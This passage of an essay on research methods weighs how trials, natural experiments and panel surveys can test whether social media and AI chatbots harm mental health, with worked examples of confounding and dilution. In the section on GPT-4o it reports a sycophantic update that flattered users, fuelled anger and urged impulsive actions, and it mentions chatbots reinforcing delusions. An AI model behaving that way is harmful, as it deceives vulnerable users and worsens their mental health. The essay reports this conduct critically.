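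Allcott later helped lead a study with about 20 times as many participants before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest, the control group, got $25 to stay off for just the first week. Having both groups deactivate made people less likely to report feeling better just because they thought the researchers expected it.

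At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved their combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of users are very unhappy, an improvement of 0.060 would reduce that share to about 9%. In a meta-analysis the researchers cite, psychological interventions improved emotional state by an average of 0.27, more than four times the effect of leaving Facebook.

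The Facebook effect seemed to come mostly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women aged 18 to 24. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are better treated as hypotheses for later studies. None of the groups they highlighted was defined by mental illness. A trial could test whether the effect is larger in people who are already mentally ill by recording diagnoses before assigning participants to groups, but it would need to include enough people with a diagnosis.

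Phone data showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The trial therefore measured the effect of Instagram compared with other apps, and provides little evidence about how it compares with time spent offline, such as an evening out. A trial that took away ChatGPT could have the same problem if patients switched to Gemini.

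Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if they had only an ordinary survey. The resulting estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, so researchers could not have corrected them by assuming that surveys always exaggerate harm. This is a reason to be cautious about the correlations between chatbot use and depression, even the small ones.

### The dispute over breaks from social media

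Smaller experiments have given mixed results, and researchers disagree about how to combine them. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect on mental health that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had grouped breaks from social media of a day or less with breaks of several weeks. They argued that people may feel worse at first because they miss the platform, and benefit only later.

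Their objection is reasonable. If short breaks lowered mood by 0.1 standard deviations and long ones raised it by 0.1, an equal mixture would average zero even though both kinds of break had an effect. But critics who regroup the studies after seeing the results also have many groupings to choose from, some of which will favour their side by chance.

The election study is more helpful than regrouping the trials again would be. Its control group also left Facebook for a week, so both groups went through any early discomfort, and the difference between them reflects the five weeks that followed. The result was a small improvement. An experiment with 100 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.14, more than twice the Facebook effect, so one would expect small trials to give inconsistent results even if that effect is real. Those results are also compatible with no effect, so the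 large trial deserves more weight.

### A month off is not a life without

Quitting a platform for a few weeks is a different treatment from never having had it. Some of the harm may take longer than a month to undo, as when a student has spent two years feeling inferior to classmates. In the college study, five semesters of access raised the probability of being in therapy for depression by around 50%, and a six-week experiment could not detect an effect that takes that long to develop. Quitting can also cause problems that never joining does not, such as losing touch with friends who are used to sending messages there.

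The same issue is more serious with chatbots. If a patient has developed a delusion over months of conversation, taking the chatbot away may leave the delusion intact. A trial would then show that stopping does not help, which is useful for the patient's doctor to know, but not that the conversations had been harmless.

One person quitting Facebook also differs from a whole college adopting it. Someone who quits by themselves still lives among people who organise their parties on it. Experiments on individuals therefore cannot measure the effects Haidt describes on a whole generation.

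Braghieri and colleagues compared the effect of Facebook's arrival at a college with the effect of quitting it in Allcott's earlier experiment. The arrival worsened severe depression by 0.07 standard deviations, and people who kept Facebook felt more depressed than those who quit, by 0.09 standard deviations. The similarity suggests that most of the harm came from a student's own use, but the researchers warn against relying on the comparison too much because the two studies covered different people, years and versions of Facebook. For chatbots, the difference between the effects of one person's use and everyone's use is probably smaller, since most conversations are private and few users would lose their friends by stopping. Trials of individuals may therefore be a better guide to the effects of chatbots than to those of social media.

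The people in these trials had also agreed to quit Facebook for a modest payment. Those who depended on it most may have refused, and a chatbot trial could similarly miss patients who will not give up their chatbot for $25 a week.

### Australia's ban

A ban could, in principle, show what happens when a whole generation leaves social media. On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The law has no penalties for the children or their parents.

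eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), from the country's online safety regulator, compares 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the ban and about three months after it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Half of the children who had kept accounts said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

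The survey has no comparison group, because the ban applied to every Australian child under 16 at once. The children were also a few months older at the second survey and had started a new school year. Older teenagers use social media more, so ageing could have hidden part of a fall in use.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the ban, so a sudden jump in social media use at the sixteenth birthday would show its effect. Of 408 teenagers followed up, only 87 were close enough to 16 for the main comparison of daily use. The estimated jump was about five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83 points, so the study could not rule out a very large effect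 in either direction. The researchers had planned it to detect a difference as large as that between 90% and 45%.

Even a larger study of this kind would have a narrow scope. Someone aged 15 years and 10 months has already used social media for years and can return to it in two months, so the comparison at 16 is closer to the deactivation experiments than to a childhood without social media. A 16-year-old with many 15-year-old friends is also still partly affected by the ban.

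Neither study yet provides much evidence about mental health. Barnes and colleagues chose social media use as their main outcome, and use has barely changed. Suppose losing an account improves wellbeing by 0.060 standard deviations, as quitting Facebook did. A fall of about 10 percentage points in the share of children with accounts would then improve average wellbeing by only 0.006 standard deviations. Detecting that by comparing two separate groups would take roughly 400,000 children in each. Researchers should therefore expect to find no change in wellbeing at this stage, whether or not social media is harmful. One expert told the Science Media Centre that it is "too early to conclude that the policy has failed".

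Attitudes have changed more than use. eSafety found that the share of children who thought most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. If the harm comes partly from the fear of missing out, this drop could help even children who have kept their accounts.

There is no sign so far that children have replaced social media with chatbots. eSafety found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*). In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, more teenagers said they had cut down on AI companions since the ban than said they had used them more.

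Barnes and colleagues plan another follow-up for December 2026, and eSafety will survey children until late 2027. eSafety also intends to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. That comparison would reintroduce selection bias, because children who get around an age check probably differ from those who do not. eSafety's plan to link the surveys to Medicare and prescription records is more promising, because it could show which children were already in treatment before December 2025 and whether the ban affected them differently.

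## New Replika users, and changes companies made to their chatbots

People choose when to start using a chatbot, whereas students did not choose when their colleges got Facebook. Some people start because their lives have just got worse. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to account for this by comparing users of Replika with similar people who did not use it. Replika is an app that provides an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, mentor or romantic partner.

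### A year before and a year after

The researchers identified 3,451 users by searching 47,923 posts on Reddit's main Replika forum, dating from January 2023 to February 2025, for the phrases "my Replika" and "my Rep". They treated each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the start of use, then collected what that person wrote anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

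They did the same for three comparison groups: 13,383 people from forums about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 13,016 from forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and 10,055 from forums about films and cute animals who had not posted about AI assistants. People in the last group had no start date, so the researchers made one up for each person. The choice of group matters because comparing Replika users with ChatGPT users would miss any harm that both products cause.

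The researchers used propensity-score matching to make the groups more alike. A propensity score here is the estimated probability that someone would become a Replika user, based on characteristics such as how often they posted, which common words they used, and how often they had expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. If a Replika user and a film fan both scored 0.3, they seemed equally likely, judging by their earlier posts, to become Replika users. The researchers sorted people into bands with similar scores, compared Replika users with the others in their band, and averaged the results.

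After matching, the largest difference in any characteristic fell from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.23, just within the researchers' limit of 0.25. Many statisticians prefer a limit of 0.1. Matching also excluded 1,467 of the 3,451 Replika users because they had extreme scores or too few counterparts in the other groups. Those excluded may include some of the most seriously ill users, whose earlier posts were probably the least like everyone else's.

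Yuan and colleagues measured outcomes with software trained on Reddit's support forums, such as those for lonely or suicidal people. The software estimated what share of each person's posts expressed a given mental state.

| Posts expressing | Replika users compared with users of other chatbots | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with general Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
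| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5% (not significant) | +15% |
| Anxiety | +2% (not significant) | −20% | +10% (not significant) |

In the researchers' difference-in-differences regressions, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts also rose significantly more among Replika users than in any comparison group. These estimates, which appear to be in percentage points, look much less dramatic: 0.44 to 0.58 for loneliness, 0.61 to 1.39 for suicidal thoughts and 1.28 to 1.83 for depression. An increase of half a percentage point is one extra post in 200, but that can be nearly double the original rate if such posts were rare to begin with.

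Some changes were more favourable. Replika users' language about grief became more positive than that of the two groups who used other technology. They also used 10% to 13% more words that the researchers class as showing "interpersonal focus", which earlier studies had linked to better wellbeing. But people who start writing about a companion will use more words about relationships whether or not they feel better.

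### A crisis just before the first post

Matching on a year's average can miss a recent crisis. Suppose that for eleven months, 2% of a woman's posts express loneliness. Her partner then leaves, and in the twelfth month the figure is 14%. Her average for the year is 3%, so the researchers match her with a man whose figure is 3% every month. She starts using Replika, which has no effect on her. Her figure stays at 14% for three more months and then returns to 2%, so her average for the second year is 5%, while the man's is still 3%. The researchers would attribute a rise of two percentage points to Replika, although her partner's departure caused all of it.

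Matching by month instead of by year would help, but only with crises that people write about on Reddit. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that life events could have affected their results, and their examples suggest such events are common. One of the 18 chatbot users they interviewed had created a companion that resembled a partner who had died. In one Reddit post, paraphrased by the researchers, a person in therapy describes losing friends and being driven "a bit crazy" by loneliness, then asks whether Replika could help and is worth the cost.

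That person seems to have posted before using Replika much, or at least before paying for it. Others may have used it for years before posting. The "start" in this study is therefore the date someone joined a forum, and joining a forum can change what people write. The software relies on words and short phrases, so it may not distinguish someone explaining on a Replika forum how lonely they used to be from someone who is lonely now.

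The resulting error could be large. Suppose the software classes 1% of a person's posts as lonely in the first year. In the second year, 5% of their posts are on Replika forums, where it classes a fifth as lonely, and it still classes 1% of the rest as lonely. The overall figure would rise to 1.95%, almost double, even if the person felt no different. The comparison groups had joined forums too, but people have less reason to discuss loneliness on a forum about Alexa.

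Replika could still have caused some of the increase. One interviewee said of having friends, "I feel like Replika is enough for me", and described trying and failing to spend more time with people. Another used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend. These accounts suggest how a companion chatbot might make one person lonelier and another less lonely, but the study reports only averages, so it does not show whether the changes were larger in people who had been writing about depression or suicide before they joined.

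### Replika's update of February 2023

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying changes that users did not choose. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could get sexual content through the app. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users worldwide. Companions that had previously engaged in sexual conversation now replied "let's change the subject". Users had no warning, so the timing of the change could not depend on how any of them felt.

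*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from the start of January up to the update with 9,721 from then to the end of February. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The proportion of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, but it fell by one point around the same date in 2022 and by four points around another Replika update in June 2023. So neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates is likely to explain the reaction.

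However, the people posting may not have been the same before and after. Posts rose from 93 a day to 374. If people who were already struggling were more likely than others to join in, the share of posts about mental health would rise even if nobody's health had changed. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this part of their research cannot establish causation.

The researchers' closer reading of the posts suggests that some of the distress was real. Of 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, and 32 of those attributed them to changes in Replika. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined their companion becoming cold rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. Random assignment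 makes this a fair comparison, but the experiment measured only what people expected to feel.

The update also makes the study by Yuan and colleagues harder to interpret, because their search began in January 2023. If most of the 12,793 posts that De Freitas and colleagues collected were on the main forum, they make up about a quarter of the posts in that search. Some people probably joined a Replika forum because the update had upset them, so the year counted as "after starting" Replika was, for them, the year after they lost part of it.

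### Three changes to GPT-4o

OpenAI has made three abrupt changes to GPT-4o or to users' access to it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the first, an update released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and, in OpenAI's words, was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

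The GPT-4o update is of limited use as a natural experiment. OpenAI made the chatbot more sycophantic overnight for hundreds of millions of people who had not asked for it, but the full update lasted only about three days, and GPT-4o was somewhat sycophantic both before and after. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders were receiving strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe. The restored version was still sycophantic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Researchers would be comparing a sycophantic model with a more sycophantic one, so finding no difference would not show that sycophancy is harmless.

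OpenAI had better data than the release dates provide. Before the release, it gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which a company typically assigns people to the old or new version at random. Going by their ratings, preferences and usage, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. But someone whose delusions a chatbot is confirming may well give it a thumbs-up, so favourable ratings cannot rule out this kind of harm. If OpenAI had also asked users about delusions or mood, it would have had a small randomised trial of sycophancy.

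The second change came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o. After protests, it restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying users. In principle, researchers could compare heavy GPT-4o users on free accounts, who lost the model, with those on paid accounts, who could get it back. Paying users probably differ from free users in income and attachment to the chatbot, but difference-in-differences allows for that if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

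OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. When it announced the date two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts that at about 100,000 people, while The Decoder suggests it could be hundreds of thousands. These users were an unusual group, because they had kept choosing an old model for six months after its replacement arrived. Some still had a way to use it, because GPT-4o remained available to software developers and determined users could set up their own version.

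The Decoder also reports that the Human Line Project has gathered about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, so these cases do not show that it was worse than other models. Neither do the hospital cases that Bergson and colleagues dated to after its release.

### Looking for a break in the trend

To estimate the effect of a sudden change, researchers often use an interrupted time series. They measure an outcome repeatedly, project the earlier trend past the date of the change, and compare the projection with what happened. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), a study of the programmers' website Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, uses the standard model:

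outcome = starting level + trend × time + jump + change in trend × time since the event

The last two terms apply only after the event. Suppose a crisis line receives 100 calls in the first week of a study and two more each week, reaching 120 in the eleventh week. A company then withdraws its chatbot. On the earlier trend, the line would receive 122 calls in the twelfth week, but it receives 130, a jump of eight. After that, calls rise by one a week instead of two, so the excess shrinks by one call each week and disappears after eight weeks. A researcher who reported only the jump would make the harm seem permanent, and one who compared average calls before and after the withdrawal would count part of the ordinary upward trend as harm.

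The method fails if something else changes the outcome at about the same time. For example, ChatGPT gained memory across conversations in the same month as the sycophantic update, so either could have caused a rise in delusions that spring. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) calls such an event a nuisance interruption and proposes combining several models, each with a different assumption about the shape of the unwanted effect. A comparison series helps if the second event affects it too. Gemini users would also be affected by exams and bad news, but not by ChatGPT's memory.

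*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 changes across many chatbots, including Replika's update, the changes to GPT-4o and Character.AI's limits on minors. It used an interrupted time series to study the 19 changes with a clear date and enough data, analysing about seven million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Forums about films, mental health and Alexa served as comparisons.

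When a company changed its chatbot, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% on average, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%. The estimated rise for suicidal thoughts was 11.5%, but the 95% interval ran from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The increase in stress then faded at a rate that would have eliminated it in about two weeks. The odds of suicidal expression rose more when the company removed something that users relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation.

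The average probably exaggerates how much updates upset users, because Do and colleagues included a change only if it had cut off access completely or there was evidence that users had reacted badly.

The study found no clear sign that changes aimed at vulnerable groups had larger effects. But it can't rule out that users who were already ill were affected more than others, because the researchers classified whole events instead of individuals. A change counted as affecting a vulnerable group if, for example, it applied only to children or to users of a therapy chatbot, so someone with schizophrenia who lost GPT-4o would count as part of the general population. With only 19 events, the study could also easily have missed a real difference.

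No published study appears to have used the GPT-4o dates or Character.AI's limits to measure patients' symptoms rather than the language of forum posts. This is less certain for outages and national blocks. Character.AI's limits would suit such a study because they depend on age. In October 2025 the company, whose users chat with invented characters, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversation by late November. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with those just over it, as Barnes and colleagues did around age 16 to study Australia's social media ban. They would need many more teenagers than that study had, and users would have to report their ages honestly.

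### Distress at losing a chatbot

Most of these changes took something away, and people can grieve for a harmful relationship as well as a good one. An increase in distress afterwards may therefore show how much people valued a chatbot, not whether it had been good for them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that some users described Character.AI's ban on minors as "absolute hell". Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, says some people may grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend because they are "losing their support system".

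Using a chatbot and losing it can both harm the same person. Suppose a chatbot adds two points to a patient's symptom score for as long as she uses it, and losing it adds five points that fade over two months. She would be three points worse in the first week without it, but two points better by the third month. A 14-day study would find that removing the chatbot harmed her, while a longer study would find that it helped. The temporary increase could still be dangerous if she is suicidal.

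The sycophantic update is valuable because it mostly added something harmful without taking a companion away, so an increase in delusions after 25 April 2025 would be hard to attribute to grief. But Do and colleagues list it as a disruption alongside shutdowns, which makes an average across all the events hard to interpret.

The type of symptom can also help separate the two effects. Grief at losing a companion should appear as sadness, anger or suicidal thoughts. If the chatbot had been reinforcing a delusion, the patient's belief in it should weaken after the change, perhaps while her mood gets worse. The Reddit studies measured loneliness, grief and other distress, but not how firmly anyone held a delusion, so they provide little evidence about the harm that psychiatrists have reported most often.

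Researchers could also study people who had not yet started using a chatbot. A 17-year-old who would have joined Character.AI in January 2026, but could not, has no lost companion to grieve, so grief could not hide an improvement in mental health among teenagers like this. They are hard to identify, because nobody has a list of people who would have joined.

### Did the change affect ill people more?

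Researchers can test for effect modification with a triple difference. They calculate one difference-in-differences for ill people and another for everyone else, then subtract the second from the first. The invented figures below show the share of people whose mental health worsened in the three months before and the three months after GPT-4o's retirement.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
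| Mental illness, used GPT-4o | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| Mental illness, used another model | 9% | 8.5% | −0.5 points |
| No mental illness, used GPT-4o | 1% | 0.8% | −0.2 points |
| No mental illness, used another model | 0.9% | 0.8% | −0.1 points |

Among ill people, deterioration fell by 1.5 points more in those who lost GPT-4o than in those who had used another model. Among people without an illness, it fell by 0.1 points more. The triple difference is therefore −1.4 points, which means that losing the model reduced deterioration by 1.4 points more in ill people than in people without an illness. It would be zero if both groups benefited equally, so researchers should also report the two separate differences.

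The final subtraction removes any influence unrelated to the retirement that changed risk by the same number of percentage points for GPT-4o users who were ill and those who weren't. But many influences multiply risk instead. Suppose GPT-4o users have an unusually hard winter that raises their risk by a tenth. The risk for ill people goes from 10% to 11%, and for the others from 1% to 1.1%. The triple difference is now 0.9 points, even though the chatbot had no effect. Researchers should therefore check whether the result also holds when they compare ratios of risk instead of differences.

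Events that affect only ill GPT-4o users are also a problem. If psychiatrists read about the retirement and called patients they knew were attached to the model, the calls might help those patients. Healthy users and patients who used other models would get no calls, so none of the comparison groups would reveal the error.

### When only 2% of patients are heavy users

Hospitals usually know who is ill but not who uses a chatbot. A researcher might therefore be tempted to look for a jump in admissions among all psychiatric patients after a chatbot changes. Suppose that 2% of patients are heavy users, and that a change to their chatbot raises their monthly risk of admission from 5% to 6%. The other 98% stay at 5%. The rate for all patients becomes:

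(0.98 × 5%) + (0.02 × 6%) = 5.02%

The heavy users' risk has risen by a fifth, but the overall rate has hardly changed, an effect called dilution. In a service with 54,000 patients, about as many as the Danish records cover, the change would add 11 admissions to the 2,700 in a normal month. Chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about 50 in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by comparing two months, researchers would need about 19 million patients in each month.

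The real changes to GPT-4o would be even harder to detect. The sycophantic update lasted about three days. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it on a given day, and even if psychiatric patients were ten times as likely to choose it, only 1% of them would have done so. If hospitals saw no rise in admissions after these dates, we would learn almost nothing about the risk to heavy users.

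Comparing only heavy users would avoid the dilution. To detect the same rise from 5% to 6%, researchers would need about 8,000 heavy users before the change and 8,000 after it, instead of 19 million patients each time. They would have to identify heavy users by their usage before the change, because people who get worse may use the chatbot more afterwards. OpenAI has the usage records to do this, but it would also need to know who was ill and who entered hospital.

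## Following the same users over time

Companies seldom change their chatbots abruptly, but users often change their own habits. Researchers can survey the same people repeatedly to see whether those who use a chatbot more go on to feel worse, and whether those who feel worse go on to use it more. The second pattern would suggest reverse causation.

### A year on Character.AI

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured wellbeing with six statements, such as "I feel lonely", and did not test for any illness. Their measure of intensity combined the time people spent chatting and signs of attachment, such as how sorry they would be to lose their chatbots.

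Baseline intensity did not directly predict later wellbeing. The standardised coefficient was −0.03 (p = 0.509), which could easily be due to chance. The harm that the researchers report is indirect, through use at follow-up. People who used the app intensively at baseline tended to do so a year later (0.42), and those who used it intensively at follow-up had slightly lower wellbeing (−0.08), after adjusting for their wellbeing and use at baseline. Multiplying the two figures gives an indirect effect of −0.03, which was statistically significant. The −0.08 is equivalent to roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point wellbeing scale.

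Only the first step of the indirect effect spans the year. The researchers measured follow-up use and follow-up wellbeing in the same survey, so we can't tell from it which changed first. Suppose a man who uses Character.AI moderately loses his job in the eleventh month, becomes miserable and starts talking to his chatbot for hours. He will report high use and low wellbeing at follow-up, and adjusting for his wellbeing a year earlier will not correct for this, because he was fine then.

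The researchers' explanation for the harm, that chatbots displace human company, has the same weakness. Heavier users at follow-up spent less time with other people, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. This pattern fits the explanation, but it could also arise if people who become depressed withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same point, so these results can't separate the two possibilities. They could have tested whether low wellbeing at baseline predicted heavier use a year later, but their models did not include this.

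To address the timing, Zhang and colleagues simulated how much each person had used the app between the two surveys. They replaced follow-up use with a weighted average of baseline and follow-up use, sometimes adding random noise. The association with wellbeing was negative whatever the weights, but it weakened as they gave baseline use more weight. This would be expected if recent unhappiness increases use, or if a chatbot's effect fades within months. The simulation cannot distinguish these explanations because it adds no new measurements.

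A second check left out the 108 people who had stopped using the app by follow-up, whose use the researchers had scored as zero. The association became somewhat stronger (−0.12), so the result does not depend on that scoring. This check does not address direction either.

### The 63% who did not return

Of the 743 original participants who did not complete the second survey, about 704 were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. Roughly nine in ten of those the researchers could still reach took part again.

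Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing at baseline were less likely to return for the second survey. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but individual users may not have become that much less satisfied, because many of the happier ones had dropped out.

Researchers can adjust for differences they measured at baseline, but it is harder to adjust for what happened to people afterwards. Suppose 200 heavy users and 200 light users join a study of a harmless chatbot. A year later, half of each group feel worse and the other half feel better. Half of the light users answer the second survey, regardless of how they feel. Among the heavy users, half of those who feel worse answer it, but only a quarter of those who feel better do, because many of them have found jobs and given up paid surveys. The second survey will then include 75 heavy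 users, of whom 50 (67%) feel worse, and 100 light users, of whom 50 (50%) feel worse, making the harmless chatbot look harmful. If heavy users who felt worse were more likely to drop out, the study could miss a real harm.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they feel. They used the number of Prolific tasks each person had successfully completed, which strongly predicted who came back. But people with plenty of time for paid surveys may be out of work, which could affect their wellbeing directly. The researchers acknowledge that the correction cannot remove bias from factors they did not observe.

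### Does loneliness come first?

Two other studies surveyed people more than twice. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) followed 1,200 students in China for one semester.

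| Study | Surveys | Did chatbot use predict later problems? | Did problems predict later chatbot use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2, about a year apart | Not directly | Not tested |
| Folk and Dunn | 4, four months apart | Yes for emotional isolation, no for social connection | Yes, on both measures |
| Hu (perceived support, not amount of use) | 3, about eight weeks apart | More social anxiety, but less loneliness in one of the two intervals | Tested, but the main text gives no figures |

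Folk and Dunn provide the best evidence that emotional isolation and chatbot use increase each other. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for advice, conversation or company four months later, and people who increased such use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. But the surveys measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still tended to use chatbots more later, though chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is a more stable trait, and so harder to change. The link from chatbot use to isolation might also be a chance finding, since it appeared on only one of two measures, and the researchers urge caution because their analyses were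 exploratory.

The researchers also asked participants about events such as moving house or a breakup, which could have skewed the results of the study of new Replika users. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that breakups tended to be followed by weaker social connection but not by more chatbot use. This makes breakups a less likely explanation for the results, although surveys four months apart could easily miss a three-week burst of chatting. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

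Hu measured how supported students felt by chatbots, using statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for". Students who felt more supported had more social anxiety at the next survey (a standardised coefficient of 0.16 in both intervals), and more anxious students were later lonelier. But feeling supported at the second survey predicted less loneliness at the third (−0.17). We can infer little from these figures about the amount of use, because a student could feel well supported after ten minutes a day or unsupported after three hours. Hu also accepts that anxious students may be more likely to seek support from AI.

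None of the three studies compared people who were already ill with people who were not. Dunn says the effect on severely lonely people is still unknown. Two other findings concern people with little social support or few social contacts, which does not mean they had a mental illness. In the Chinese study, chatbot support predicted less loneliness among students with strong support from family and friends, but not clearly among those with little. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes earlier research from the laboratory that ran the Character.AI study. In that earlier research, users with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing.

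Hu reports that 55.0% of participants scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire at the second survey and 72.9% did at the third, which might suggest they were closer to a clinical group. At least one of these percentages is probably wrong, because the average scores at the two surveys were almost identical, at 12.39 and 12.45, with a similar spread.

### Differences between people and changes within them

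Most repeated surveys use a cross-lagged panel model. It predicts loneliness at one survey from chatbot use at the previous one, adjusting for earlier loneliness. It also predicts chatbot use from earlier loneliness, adjusting for earlier chatbot use. In this model, a stable difference between people can look like an effect of chatbot use on loneliness, or the reverse.

Suppose that chatbot use and loneliness never affect each other, but people who are usually lonelier also tend to use chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.3 between their usual levels. Some people answer each survey in an unusual week, so answers on either measure correlate at only 0.7 from one survey to the next. In the model, chatbot use will then predict later loneliness with a coefficient of about 0.07, and loneliness will predict later chatbot use equally well. This happens because loneliness in one week is an imperfect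 measure of how lonely someone usually is, and their chatbot use supplies some of the missing information. A researcher could report this as a vicious circle in which loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, and the false effect is nearly as large as the association in the Character.AI study.

The random-intercept version of the model, which Ellen Hamaker and colleagues proposed in 2015, estimates each person's usual level of both measures and analyses only departures from it. Researchers can then ask whether a woman who uses a chatbot more than usual becomes lonelier than usual for her, regardless of how lonely she is compared with other people.

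Researchers need at least three surveys to tell whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first. Two surveys show only one change in each, over the same period. With a third, researchers can check whether people whose use was unusually high at the second survey were unusually lonely at the third. The basic statistical model also requires three surveys. With two, it has 13 unknown quantities but only 10 variances and covariances to estimate them from, while with three it has 20 unknowns and 21 variances and covariances.

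A margin of one is narrow, and Hu could not get a stable solution from the random-intercept model. The published results come from the traditional model, so stable differences between students might explain them. Folk and Dunn's four surveys allow a wider margin for this kind of analysis. But even perfectly separating out stable differences would not account for something that changes along with chatbot use, such as a patient's sleep.

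### Each patient's weeks compared with one another

Surveys months apart are too infrequent to study relapse, which can develop within days. The self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington developed in the 1990s to study vaccine side effects, works with periods of days or weeks. Researchers include only people who had the event, such as a relapse. They divide each person's time into exposed and unexposed periods and test whether events occur at a higher rate during the exposed periods.

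In an invented example, researchers follow 100 patients for 50 weeks each. Every patient uses a chatbot heavily in 10 of those weeks and relapses once during the 50 weeks.

| | Weeks observed | Relapses | Relapses per 1,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-use weeks | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Other weeks | 4,000 | 70 | 17.5 |

High-use weeks make up a fifth of the time, so about 20 of the 100 relapses should fall in them by chance, but 30 do. The other 70 relapses are spread over four times as many weeks, which is 17.5 for the same amount of time. The rate ratio is therefore 30 ÷ 17.5, or 1.71 (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 2.6).

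A patient's genes, childhood and long-standing diagnosis are the same in high-use weeks as in other weeks, so they cannot produce this ratio, even if nobody has measured them. This is a large advantage over comparing heavy users with light users. But the method does not remove influences that vary during the year. For example, Ms. A's change of medication and lost sleep could each have made a high-use week more dangerous than her other weeks.

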